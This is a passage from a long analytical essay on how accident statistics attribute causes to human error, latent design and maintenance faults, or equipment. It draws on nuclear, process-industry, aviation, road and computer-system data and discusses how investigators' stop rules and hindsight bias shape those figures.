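The two active errors came last, and the conditions in the first five rows made both more likely. The indicator light worked as designed. Engineers could have proved that it always matched the signal, and the proof would have remained valid all morning while the valve was open.

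### The root causes in the Institute's reports

A single accident cannot show how common this pattern is. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American utilities' own safety body, published an analysis of 180 significant event reports that its members submitted in 1983 and 1984. Its analysts found 387 root causes, about two per report. They attributed 52% to human performance, 33% to design, 7% to manufacturing and 3% to external causes, and classed the other 5% as other or unknown.

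Deficient procedures or documents were the largest group within human performance, at 43%. Lack of knowledge or training made up 18%, and failure to follow procedures 16%. The rest included poor planning, miscommunication and weak supervision.

Reason used these figures to argue for the importance of latent failures. He concluded that at least 92% of the root causes were man-made, since people also design and manufacture the equipment, and that operators initiated only about 8%.

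| Whose errors count | Share of the 387 root causes |
|---|---|
| Operators who initiated the problem | About 8% |
| Everyone in the human performance category | 52% |
| Designers and manufacturers as well | 92% |

Reason does not show how he reached 8%, but it is close to the share for failure to follow procedures (16% of 52%, or 8.3%). If he used that share, the figure leaves out operators who followed the procedures but misunderstood the plant, as at Three Mile Island, and is probably too low.

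These figures are also shares of causes, so they aren't directly comparable with the aviation figures, which are shares of accidents. If an event has one operator error and three design faults, operator error makes up only a quarter of its causes, but a researcher counting events would record it as involving operator error.

### Latent and active errors in high-risk events

In 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (NUREG/CR-6753), in which a team at a national laboratory in Idaho tried to measure how much human error adds to the risk of a reactor accident.

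The team began with events from 1992 to 1997 in which, by an earlier programme's rating, problems at the plant had raised the probability of damage to the reactor's core to at least 1 in 100,000. It gave priority to events that special inspection teams had investigated, and added two later ones. It reviewed 48 events, set aside 11 in which no human action was a root cause, and analysed the other 37. Because the team selected the 37 this way, the presence of human error in all of them is not a finding.

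The team found 270 errors in the 37 events, of which 220 were latent and 50 were active. Every event included at least one latent error, and the average event had about seven errors in total.

| Area of work | Latent errors | Active errors | Events with such an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 31 | 41 | 54% |
| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 | 81% |
| Maintenance | 54 | 4 | 76% |
| Correcting known problems | 33 | 0 | 41% |
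| Procedures | 25 | 1 | 38% |
| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 | 30% |

Most of the active errors were in operations. But design errors appeared in four-fifths of the events, while operations errors, active or latent, appeared in barely half. In 41% of the events, the plant's owner had failed to act on a bad trend, an industry notice or a known design problem, much as Babcock & Wilcox had in 1978.

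The ratio of about four latent errors to one active error is a count, so it does not show that latent errors carry four times the risk. An event lasts hours or days, while the years before it leave far more time for errors, so investigators who look further back will nearly always find more latent ones. Events with more errors were also not riskier than events with fewer. When the preliminary ratio came out in 2000, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety advisers noted in *NRC Program on Human Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that someone still had to work out what it meant for risk.

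The Idaho team did this for the 23 events that its computer models could handle. For each, it calculated

human contribution = (*P*ₕ − *P*₀) / (*P*ₑ − *P*₀),

where *P*₀ is the normal probability of core damage, *P*ₑ is the probability given everything that went wrong in the event, and *P*ₕ is the probability given only the failures that the team blamed on people. If the normal probability is 1 in 100,000, the event raises it to 11 in 100,000 and the human failures alone would raise it to 9 in 100,000, the human contribution is 8/10, or 80%.

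The study's summary gives the average contribution as 62%, but in its table of the 23 events, most are at 100% and the average is above 90%. Both figures depend on a generous rule for assigning blame. The team attributed a component's failure entirely to people if it had been influenced by any one of poor maintenance, a mistake in operation, a faulty procedure, a lack of knowledge or a delay in fixing a known fault. The team called this a screening analysis, and the result is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

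The calculation also counts only the harm people did. Operating crews brought every one of these events under control, but the figures don't reflect this, as the study's introduction acknowledges. Anyone using the 62% to argue for removing operators would have to account for the accidents operators prevented, which the study did not estimate.

### Where the 80% and the 70% come from

Many safety courses teach a tidier set of numbers. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), written for the department's own sites and contractors, attributes about 80% of events to human error and 20% to equipment failure. It attributes 70% of the human errors to weaknesses in the organization and 30% to individual workers.

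The handbook's note for this passage cites one page each from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) and Reason's *Human Error* (1990), but no dataset. Reason's article from 1990 contains neither an 80–20 nor a 70–30 split. Its figures from INPO are the 52%, 92% and 8% above.

The handbook supports the 80% figure better than the 70% figure. It reports that INPO attributed three of every four significant events between 1995 and 1999 to human error, and that human error was a common factor in 21 of 26 events (81%) that damaged reactor fuel. Both figures come from selected sets of serious events, but they suggest a share near 80%.

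The handbook's third piece of support is weaker. It cites the Idaho study as showing that human error was a factor in 79% of the events that plants report to the regulator. The closest figure in the study is 37 of 48 events, or 77%. Those 48 provide little evidence about ordinary reports, because they were a small group of unusually risky events that the team chose partly from a database of human performance problems.

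In the Idaho study, 220 of the 270 errors (81%) were latent, which, like the handbook's 70%, suggests that organizations contribute more than individuals. But the 81% is a share of errors, and many of the 220 were mistakes by individual designers and mechanics that went undetected for a while, so whether they all count as organizational weaknesses depends on how that term is defined.

The same split appears outside the department in GNEII's *Human Performance Improvement (HPI) Overview* (2016), a set of slides for nuclear trainees, and in ISHN's *Don't dismiss hidden safety traps*, a trade magazine article. The article attributes the split to "references from the nuclear power industry" but soon afterwards refers to 70% of incidents, whereas the handbook's numbers give 56% (70% of 80%). The Department of Energy still listed the handbook on its website in April 2026.

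Maintenance errors appear less often in records of ordinary failures. *Human Reliability, Error, and Human Factors in Engineering Maintenance* (2009), a textbook, describes a study of more than 4,400 maintenance records from 1992 to 1994 at a nuclear plant. About 7.5% of the failures were human errors in maintenance, whereas 76% of the events in the Idaho study involved such an error. Part of the gap arises because a serious event involves many parts of the plant, which gives more chances for at least one error. If each of ten unrelated failures had a 7.5% chance of being a maintenance error, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or 54%. Investigators also examine a serious event much more closely than a repair crew examines a leaking pump, so they find errors that a routine record would miss.

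### Putting a probability on an operator's error

Accident records describe past errors, but regulators also need to estimate errors that people might make in the future. In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, break each sequence into equipment failures and human errors, and combine the probabilities. Human reliability analysis is the part of this work that deals with people. Analysts identify the human actions that matter, add them to the model and assign each a probability of failure.

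SPAR-H, a method that the Idaho laboratory developed for the NRC, starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for a simple action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, such as stress, training and the quality of the displays, and multiplies the starting value by a factor for each.

Suppose a crew has to recognize a leak in a reactor. High stress doubles the probability that it will fail, and moderate complexity doubles it again, so the estimate is

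0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

Now suppose that the control panel is misleading. The factor for this is 50, which would give a probability of 2, and no probability can exceed 1. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. With *M* for the product of the factors, here 200,

*P* = 0.01*M* / (0.01(*M* − 1) + 1) = 2 / 2.99 ≈ 0.67.

The crew's estimated chance of missing the leak rises from 4% to 67% with no change in the crew, so most of the "human error" in the second estimate is due to the panel.

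The method can also deal with Leveson's complaint about independence. Suppose a second operator checks the first, and each misses a problem 1% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But two people who share the same training and look at the same panel tend to make the same mistake. THERP, an older method whose rules SPAR-H borrows here, sets the second person's chance of failure under high dependence at (1 + *p*)/2, where *p* is the usual chance. That is 0.505, so both miss the problem about once in 200 times. The checker still catches about half of the first operator's misses, but the chance that both miss is about 50 times higher than the independent calculation suggests. The Idaho team had found errors in design and maintenance that led to one another, and thought risk models needed to treat this kind of dependence more carefully.

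Researchers have tested several methods of estimating the probability of human error by having analysts predict how crews will do in a simulator and then running the crews through the same emergencies. An international study did this first. In a later American study, several teams applied each method, so that the researchers could distinguish a method's weaknesses from an analyst's. They found that analysts applied parts of the methods differently, which can produce different probabilities for the same task, and concluded that the methods needed to become more consistent.

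It would take thousands of simulator runs to confirm an error probability as low as SPAR-H's 0.001. If 15 crews attempt a task and all succeed, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 18%, since crews with that failure rate would produce 15 successes in a row about once in 20 tries. Simulators can therefore reveal a task that crews often get wrong, such as one with a misleading panel, but the small probabilities that analysts assign to well-designed tasks rest largely on judgement.

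## Specification and maintenance errors in process plants and computer systems

Before an operator uses a control panel, other people have specified, designed, built and installed the system behind it, and technicians and engineers have since repaired and altered it. In the nuclear events that the Idaho team reviewed, design and maintenance together produced more errors than operations did. Accident records from process plants and computer systems also point to errors by these people, although much of the damage in process plants starts with a worn-out pipe or pump.

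### Errors by life-cycle phase

A system's life cycle is the series of stages from first specification to daily use. An error at any stage can burst the pipe in the pump example, even if the operator correctly types 5 bar. HSE sorted 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the stage at which the primary cause arose. The news item *60% of control system accidents 'are waiting to happen'* reports each stage's share, shown here beside an invented case.

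| Phase | Share of HSE's 34 incidents | How it could happen at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | An engineer asks the controller to hold the average pressure at the target and overlooks short surges |
| Design and implementation | 15% | A programmer makes an arithmetic slip, so the controller delivers 8 bar instead of 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | A fitter connects the sensor to the wrong pipe |
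| Operation and maintenance | 15% | A technician recalibrates the sensor wrongly, or the operator types 8 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | A crew fits a section of pipe that bursts at 4 bar, and nobody lowers the highest permitted target |

Everyone in the last column made an error in Reason's sense. The share of human error is therefore 100% if all their errors count, but at most 15% if only operators' errors do, because HSE grouped operation with maintenance. A proof that the controller meets its specification would have prevented only the programmer's slip.

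HSE published the analysis in 1995 and left it unchanged in the second edition of *Out of control* (2003) because it judged that the lessons still applied. HSE concluded that the causes of about 60% of the failures were already present before the system started to operate. Specification and design alone account for 59%.

These percentages rest on few cases, since 44% of 34 is 15 incidents and 15% is five. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share for specification could plausibly lie between 29% and 61%, and these incidents were not chosen at random. HSE wrote the booklet to draw attention to the technical causes of control-system failure, so it had little reason to include accidents in which an operator misused a control system that was working well. The study is good evidence that specifications are a common weak point when control systems fail, but it can't show how often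 operators cause accidents in industry as a whole.

HSE also gave each incident a single primary cause, which raises the same problem as in the aviation counts. *Control*, a chapter of the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that drew its firefighting water from a mains supply. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff could bring in another supply. When someone shut off the mains by mistake, the water trapped in the line stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The alarm detected low pressure correctly, but its designers had wanted it to detect a loss of water.

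The person who closed the valve made an operating error, and the designers who chose to measure pressure made a specification error. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002), who plan a successor to HSE's study in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, acknowledge that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the causes of one incident differently, and that both could be right. They planned to develop a better classification and test it on typical incidents, because companies already give the largest ones special treatment.

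### Equipment failure in the largest oil and gas losses

The insurance broker Marsh has collected data on major losses in the oil, gas and petrochemical industries for nearly 50 years. For the latest edition of its report, *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry 1974 – 2025*, Marsh analysed the causes of about 80 of the losses, beginning with the immediate cause, the event that set off each accident.

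Marsh distinguishes mechanical integrity failures, in which equipment fails because of wear, damage or a defect, from non-mechanical failures, in which people run the plant outside its safe limits or procedures. The only new entry in the top 100, a February 2025 fire at a California refinery, has features of the second kind. Hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire while workers were preparing for maintenance, and Marsh lists poor control of the work as a contributing factor.

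Natural catastrophes caused 16% of the losses at refineries, petrochemical plants, gas plants and storage terminals. The rest were split almost evenly between mechanical and non-mechanical failures. In the popular account of aviation, by contrast, machines cause only a fifth of accidents.

Other insurers also attribute a large share of losses to equipment. The Lloyd's Market Association, an organization of London insurers, studied 20 years of major onshore losses, excluding natural catastrophes. According to Marsh's *The 100 Largest Losses 1978-2017* (2018), the association attributed about 43% of them to mechanical integrity failure. Corrosion of process piping, mostly internal, caused 70% of those, or about 30% of all the losses. Marsh later cites the same study as attributing 57% of man-made losses to mechanical integrity failure. The two figures add up to 100%, so one may be the remainder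 mistaken for the share, but both are at least twice the popular figure of 20%.

Corrosion is slow, however, and inspectors can look for it. The association traced a significant proportion of the mechanical failures to inadequate or incomplete inspection, or to poor control of construction materials. The explosion at the Big Spring refinery in Texas in February 2008 shows how easily equipment can escape attention. Investigators believe that a propylene pump failed and released a cloud of vapour, which then ignited. The pump had a long barrel that sat below ground. When insurers' engineers checked similar pumps at other refineries, they found no common practice for inspecting them, and some barrels had not been inspected since they were installed.

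A database would record Big Spring as an equipment failure. An investigator who asked why nobody looked inside such pumps would trace the failure to people and organizations, much as NACA's committee did with the cracked gear tooth.

Marsh's own figures change in the same way when it classifies losses by which safeguards failed. It sorts safeguards into hardware (such as gas detectors), management systems (such as inspection and training) and emergency controls (such as fire plans). A single loss can involve several failed safeguards. Of all the safeguard failures Marsh recorded, about 57% were in management systems, 30% in hardware and 13% in emergency controls. At refineries and similar plants, inspection came up most often. A corroded pipe can therefore count as a mechanical failure in one Marsh chart and a management failure in another.

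Marsh considers the 57% well supported because it agrees with two other findings that Marsh calls independent. When Marsh's engineers rate a site, management systems make up 55% of the score, hardware 30% and emergency controls 15%. Nearly 70% of the more than 5,000 recommendations they made over five years concerned management systems. But Marsh's staff produced all three sets of numbers using the same three categories, and people who expect to find management failures will probably find more of them. Marsh attributes the pattern in its recommendations partly to cost, since a company can rewrite a procedure far more easily than it can move a storage tank.

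### Ageing plants and mistakes in maintenance

Equipment may become more reliable over time, as the popular account assumes, in an industry that keeps buying better machines, but a single plant gets older. An earlier edition, Marsh's *100 largest losses in the hydrocarbon industry*, reports an analysis by the insurer Liberty Specialty Markets. In a plant's first ten years, most losses come from failures in operations. Losses become less frequent as the staff gain experience, then rise steeply in number and size once the plant is more than 30 years old. Mechanical integrity failures account for 65% of losses in these older plants.

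So the share due to equipment grows as a plant ages, the reverse of what supposedly happened in aviation. This matters because many plants are old. Marsh estimates that refineries and petrochemical plants average about 45 years old worldwide and 61 in North America.

Doing more maintenance to prevent failures also gives people more chances to make mistakes. The regulator HSE warns in *Maintenance error* that even experienced, well-motivated technicians make simple slips that can start a major accident. They may put a part back incorrectly, skip a step, fit the wrong replacement or leave a safety device disconnected.

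Errors also arise when one group of workers hands over to another. The explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988 killed 167 people. Marsh concludes from it that shifts must communicate clearly and that everyone must know which equipment is under repair. An operator who starts a pump without knowing that a technician has removed part of it makes an operating error, but the missing information is a maintenance failure.

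Piper Alpha also topped Marsh's 2018 list of the costliest losses, with about $2 billion in property damage. The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people but is not in the top 20. Marsh ranks accidents by property damage and excludes injuries and deaths from its figures, so its results apply to expensive accidents, which aren't always the deadliest.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that processes components of petrol. They overfilled its raffinate splitter, a tall distillation tower that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Flammable liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch releases, with a stack open to the air. According to a digest from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2025), the drum rapidly overfilled and liquid shot out of the stack like a geyser,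 leading to explosions and fires. The accident killed 15 people and injured 180 (CSB, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007).

The operators had been working with misleading instruments, according to early evidence reported in EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005). An alarm warned of a high level in the tower at 3:05 a.m., but several other alarms that should have warned the operators never sounded. From 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at about 1:20 p.m., the level indicator showed the liquid falling back towards normal, so an operator who trusted it had reason to believe that the problem was going away.

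In October 2005 the CSB's investigators said that nobody should have restarted the tower, because the level indicator, a level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion*, 2005). Restarting it was an operating decision, but it mattered only because of earlier maintenance failures.

The number of deaths depended on trailer placement and stack design as well as on the level in the tower. All 15 victims were in or around work trailers, some as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum. If the trailers had stood much farther away, the same overfilling would probably have killed far fewer people. The stack was open, and BP's interim report, *Fatal Accident Investigation Report*, concluded that a flare, which burns off released gas, would have made the accident less severe.

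BP and the CSB emphasized different causes of the explosion. In its final report, in December 2005, BP still held that personnel failures had played a major role. According to EHS Today, BP found that its staff's failure to follow established procedures had led to the overfilling, and called this one of the critical factors behind the explosion. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the CSB blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation". It wanted the federal workplace safety regulator to make refineries and chemical plants assess how mergers, reorganizations, staff cuts and budget cuts affect safety.

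The two accounts overlap more than these statements suggest. BP's interim report identified four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened. According to Oil & Gas Journal, they included the siting of the trailers and the design of the stack. The CSB's conclusion also does not clear the operators of overfilling the tower. But the CSB's wider explanation deserves more weight, because BP, unlike the CSB, had an obvious interest in stressing procedures that its workers had broken. The CSB also says it interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

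Texas City would be difficult to place in any of the counts above. In Marsh's terms, overfilling a tower is a non-mechanical failure, because people took the plant outside its safe limits, while a false reading from a level indicator is a mechanical one. HSE's *About Electrical, Control and Instrumentation (E, C&I)* cites the accident as one caused by a failure to control process conditions or by electrical risks, which covers both operators and instruments.

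### Deaths in accidents involving computers

Accidents involving computers are also hard to classify, because the machine, its program and its user can each be at fault. In *Computer-related accidental death*, MacKenzie (1994) considers what an empirical study of fatal accidents involving computers should include, and defines each word of the title before turning to the data.

The count depends on how "accident" and "related" are defined. A guided missile that kills its intended target involves a computer, but the death is not an accident. "Related" is harder to define, because a loose definition would include every crash of an aircraft with a computer on board, while a strict one might exclude a crash in which the pilots misread a computer's display.

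MacKenzie then divides the causes into physical faults (a failed chip, for example), software errors (a wrong formula in a program, for example) and problems of human-computer interaction. The last category covers interaction with medical devices, military systems, aircraft, robots and other automated plant.

This last category is broader than operator error, because a confusing device or label can lead people into mistakes, as it did at the Canadian cancer centre. At a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators received so many alarms that they struggled to work out what was happening. A cloud of vapour then escaped from the flare system and exploded. Marsh notes that insurers' engineers now often recommend removing unnecessary alarms.

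Counting deaths also lets a few large accidents strongly influence the result. Suppose 20 small accidents kill one person each, and investigators attribute eight to software errors, four to physical faults and eight to human-computer interaction. Then an airliner crashes and kills 180 people after its crew misunderstood what the autopilot was doing.

| | Software errors | Physical faults | Human-computer interaction |
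|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 small accidents alone | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| With the crash counted as human-computer interaction | 4% | 2% | 94% |
| With the crash counted as a software error | 94% | 2% | 4% |

The share of deaths attributed to software rises from 4% to 94% if one crash is counted as a software accident. The share of accidents rises only from 38% to 43%, because the crash is one of 21. Both methods are reasonable. Deaths measure harm better, but a share of deaths is stable only after many large accidents, which are rare.

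Small accidents may also be missing from the record. The International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia of Occupational Health and Safety (2011) says that companies make computer failures public only when these are of general interest, and that most such failures injure nobody. Researchers who rely on published reports will therefore tend to find the spectacular cases and miss many accidents in which a robot or machine tool hurt a single worker. MacKenzie calls for systematic data collection.

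MacKenzie also discusses self-negating prophecies, predictions that turn out false because people act on them. Fear of faulty software could work this way. Engineers who expect a program to be dangerous may test it more thoroughly or add a mechanical backup, and then few people die. The low number of deaths from software would then be partly due to the fear, and might rise if engineers came to trust the software and dropped the precautions.

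### Requirements errors in spacecraft software

An accident record contains only the errors that got past every check. To find the others, a researcher has to examine systems before anyone uses them. Lutz (1993) did this for Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets, in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. An embedded system is a computer built into a larger machine, such as the controller in a pump.

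Lutz examined errors that engineers found during integration and system testing, when they join the parts of a spacecraft and test the whole. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo counted as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz was interested in errors in requirements, the individual demands that make up a specification.

Testing caught all 209 errors before the software went into use, so none of them caused an accident. That could support an optimistic view, since the checks worked, but so many serious errors in two carefully built systems also show how much depended on the last stage of testing. HSE's incidents, which nobody had caught in time, are consistent with this less optimistic reading, since specification errors were the largest group among them.

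Better specification at the start would help, but it may not be enough. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, find that for many complicated systems, including spacecraft, engineers keep discovering requirements after the system is in use.

An engineer who discovers a missing requirement in a working system has two main options. One is to change the system, but changes after commissioning were the primary cause of a fifth of HSE's incidents. The other is to leave the system alone and give operators a new instruction. If an operator later forgets the instruction and something goes wrong, the investigator may well record a lapse by the operator, although the requirement had been missing from the beginning.

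## How investigators come to name human error as a cause

When an operator forgets an instruction that exists only because an engineer missed a requirement, an investigator can name the operator, the engineer or both as the cause. The choice depends heavily on how far back the investigator looks, because the facts of the accident do not settle it. Some safety researchers argue that this is a large part of why "human error" appears so often in accident records.

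### Where an investigation stops

Suppose again that the pipe in the pump example bursts at 8 bar. It bursts because the operator typed 8 instead of 5. The panel accepted the 8 because nobody had asked for a limit. Nobody had asked because the factory bought a standard panel to save money, and it needed to save money because a competitor had cut its prices. Every answer raises another "why", and nothing in the chain shows where to stop.

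In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that accident investigators depend on a pragmatic stop rule, a practical test for when to end the analysis. They tend to stop at something unusual that they can explain in familiar terms and know how to remedy. A mistyped number passes this test easily, since everyone has mistyped something and a factory can retrain its staff. An investigator who works backwards from the accident also reaches the operator early.

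Rasmussen complained that investigators typically find the "root cause" in an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, process operator or train driver. Companies then put great effort into training and safety campaigns.

A stop rule is reasonable for a board that exists to prevent accidents, because the board should look for things it can change, and it can't change a competitor's prices. But researchers make a mistake when they count the stopping points and treat the totals as a measure of what causes accidents. Suppose a manufacturer starts selling a panel with an adjustable limit. Investigators can now recommend that panel as a remedy, so they may record some bursts as design faults that they would once have recorded as operator error, even though operators mistype as often as before.

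Investigators also bring their own ideas of how accidents happen. One who sees an accident as a sequence of events, like falling dominoes, will look for the first event, while one who uses the Swiss cheese model will look for gaps in the defences. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sums this up as "what you look for is what you find". Investigation manuals contain such models too, though rarely explicitly. The models also affect what gets fixed, because fixes address the causes that investigators find.

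*The context and habits of accident investigation practices* reports a questionnaire study of 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. The investigators differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. This doesn't prove that their beliefs shape their findings, since people may cause a larger share of the accidents in some sectors. The investigators also thought they had too few staff, and an investigator who is short of time has another reason to stop investigating early.

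### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

An investigator who traces an accident back to the operator already knows the outcome when judging whether the operator acted reasonably. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, describes three experiments on how knowing the outcome affects judgement.

In the first, students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told how the war ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Others read the same account with an added sentence saying that the British had won, and gave it 57.2%. The added sentence raised estimates whether or not it was true. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among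 those who read no ending.

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. In every one, people who read that an outcome had occurred thought it had been more likely than people who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Measured in odds, the effect was largest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. This matters for accident investigation because most accidents seem unlikely before they happen.

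The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.11. Investigators at Three Mile Island could likewise see at once that two valve lights mattered, but the operators had to notice them in a control room where dozens of alarms were lit.

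Fischhoff acknowledged that some of this revision could be sensible, since a person who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare. So he told other students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked students to guess the answers of other people who had not known the outcome, the error was 8.7 points. An investigator who asks what a pilot should have expected faces much the same task.

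FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of these results and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found the bias again, but Seda and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the original experiment had low replicability. Fischhoff's exact figures are also uncertain because most of his groups had only about 20 people. His subjects were students who spent half an hour on short passages, whereas an investigation board has months and a flight recorder. The bias probably exists, but these experiments don't show that it adds nine points to an investigator's judgement.

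### Human error as a symptom

David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, sees hindsight as a reason to distrust the label "human error". *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) discusses how knowing the outcome affects the attribution of error. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes a warning from Woods and others that reviewers who know the outcome simplify the problem people faced. The reviewers overlook the uncertainties and competing demands of the moment, so the right choice looks "crystal clear". On this view, "human error" is a judgement that people make afterwards, and an investigator who reaches it still has to explain most of what happened.

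Sidney Dekker, a critic of the Swiss cheese model, contrasts an old view, in which human error causes accidents in systems that would otherwise be safe, with a new view, in which error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. In *The Field Guide*, Dekker (2017) calls the old view the "bad apple theory", because managers who hold it try to solve the problem by getting rid of a few unreliable people. He denies that accidents have a root or primary cause, and he teaches investigators to reconstruct how the situation looked, minute by minute, to the people in it.

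Dekker's *Punishing People or Learning from Failure* links errors to people's tools, tasks and organizations. Many airlines, for example, promise not to ask awkward questions when a pilot breaks off a landing. A pilot on a poor approach then has less reason to press on to keep to the schedule, so the airline has made a dangerous decision less likely without replacing anyone.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer, devotes a section of her book *Engineering a Safer World* to whether operators cause most accidents. She regards operators' behaviour as a product of their working environment, including the system's design. She also thinks that the choice of events in a causal chain is subjective and that such chains tend to leave out wider causes. Operators act on a mental model of how the system behaves, which may be wrong for reasons that have little to do with carelessness, as at Three Mile Island. Leveson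 also warns against confusing safety with reliability, since a system can do harm even when every part works as intended.

The operator at the pump did type 8, though, and that would have been a slip even if the pipe had held. Hindsight is a bigger problem for mistakes, because a reviewer has to judge whether a plan was reasonable, and almost any plan looks worse after it has failed.

Errors are predictable enough to be worth counting. A misleading instrument panel reliably produces more of them, and designers can plan for that. Baker's count of airline mishaps showed that poor decisions by pilots had become much rarer but poor handling of the aircraft had not, which is useful to anyone who designs pilot training. Hindsight may have inflated the count, because the pilot who coded the reports knew how every flight had ended. But if it inflated the count by the same proportion in every period,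 it did not create the trend.

Critics answer that classifying an error does not explain it, and that an investigator who writes "organizational failure" instead of "operator failure" may only have moved the blame to someone else. This objection is strong for a single accident but weaker for a thousand, where a count can indicate which tasks people often get wrong, even if it doesn't explain why. But people most often use counts to divide responsibility between people and machines, and counts are poorly suited to that.

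### The 94% of road crashes attributed to drivers

In a US study of road crashes, investigators attributed an even larger share to human error than the 80% often quoted for aviation. *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that investigators assigned the "critical reason" for a crash to a driver in 94% of cases, to a vehicle in 2%, and to the environment, such as a slick road or glare, in another 2%. In the rest, they did not know the reason. The percentages come from 5,470 crashes involving light vehicles between 2005 and 2007, which NHTSA weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide.

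NHTSA defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. It is often the last failure in the chain of events, and investigators normally chose only one per crash. The definition therefore acts as a stop rule, because an investigator working backwards from the collision stops at the nearest failure, which in a moving car is usually something the driver did. NHTSA cautions that the critical reason "is not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" and does not assign fault.

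If a driver takes a sharp, badly signed bend too fast on worn tyres and crashes, the investigator can assign the critical reason to the driver, because NHTSA lists "too fast for the curve" as a decision error. The survey also collected other factors that made a crash more likely, but the 94% does not include them. Road design was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of the 2.2 million crashes, though few road engineers would conclude that it matters that little.

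The 2% for vehicles is weak for a different reason. Investigators mostly looked at the vehicles from the outside, so they found faults that were easy to see, such as bad tyres, and could have missed internal problems. NHTSA warns that the figures may not represent these.

Streetsblog USA's *The 94% Error* (2020) criticized officials and organizations for repeating the 94% figure as if it measured what causes crashes. In one small example, a Maine resident submitted NHTSA's note to the state legislature in support of a bill, with a statement that drivers cause 94% of accidents, that mechanical failure causes only 2%, and that no data suggest vehicle safety inspections make roads safer. Those percentages came from a survey in which nobody inspected the vehicles thoroughly.

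The survey is still useful, for example to an engineer designing a collision warning. Among the critical reasons assigned to drivers, 41% were failures of recognition, such as inattention or not looking properly, and 33% were bad decisions, such as misjudging a gap. But the 94% figure does not show how many crashes automated driving would prevent, since a machine can also misjudge a gap. Nor does it limit what other remedies could prevent to the remaining 6%. If drivers erred in 94 of 100 crashes and a safer road would have prevented 30 of those 94, road builders could prevent 30% of all crashes even if drivers kept making the same errors.

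### Organizations in the NTSB's major reports

If investigators always stopped at the person closest to the accident, their reports would rarely mention anyone else. Holloway and Johnson checked this in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, using all 114 major accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. The reports covered aircraft, trains, road vehicles, ships, pipelines and hazardous materials. The two researchers separately split the board's findings into individual causes and classified them.

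One report concerned a bus that ran off a highway at Victor, New York, in June 2002. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the driver fell asleep after deliberately getting too little rest. It said a second driver contributed by doing nothing to stop him, and the bus company and its parent company contributed by supervising their drivers poorly. It also said the lack of passenger restraints made the accident more severe. One of the two researchers counted two human errors, two company failures and one design fault.

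Holloway and Johnson's totals count errors by operators and mechanics under "individuals" and failures by companies and regulators under "organizations". Where the two researchers' results differ, the table gives both as a range.

| | All 114 reports: share of causes | All 114 reports: share of reports | 30 aviation reports: share of causes | 30 aviation reports: share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
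| Individuals | 31–32% | 59–67% | 42–43% | 70–73% |
| Organizations | 49–50% | 77–83% | 44–47% | 63% |
| Equipment | 16–17% | 41–46% | 12–15% | 33–37% |

The researchers concluded that, in these reports, the NTSB did not blame most accidents simply on human error and its investigators did not stop as soon as they had found a person to blame, contrary to two common complaints. Only 15 or 16 of the 114 reports, depending on the researcher, named individuals without naming an organization, while between 33 and 40 named organizations without naming an individual.

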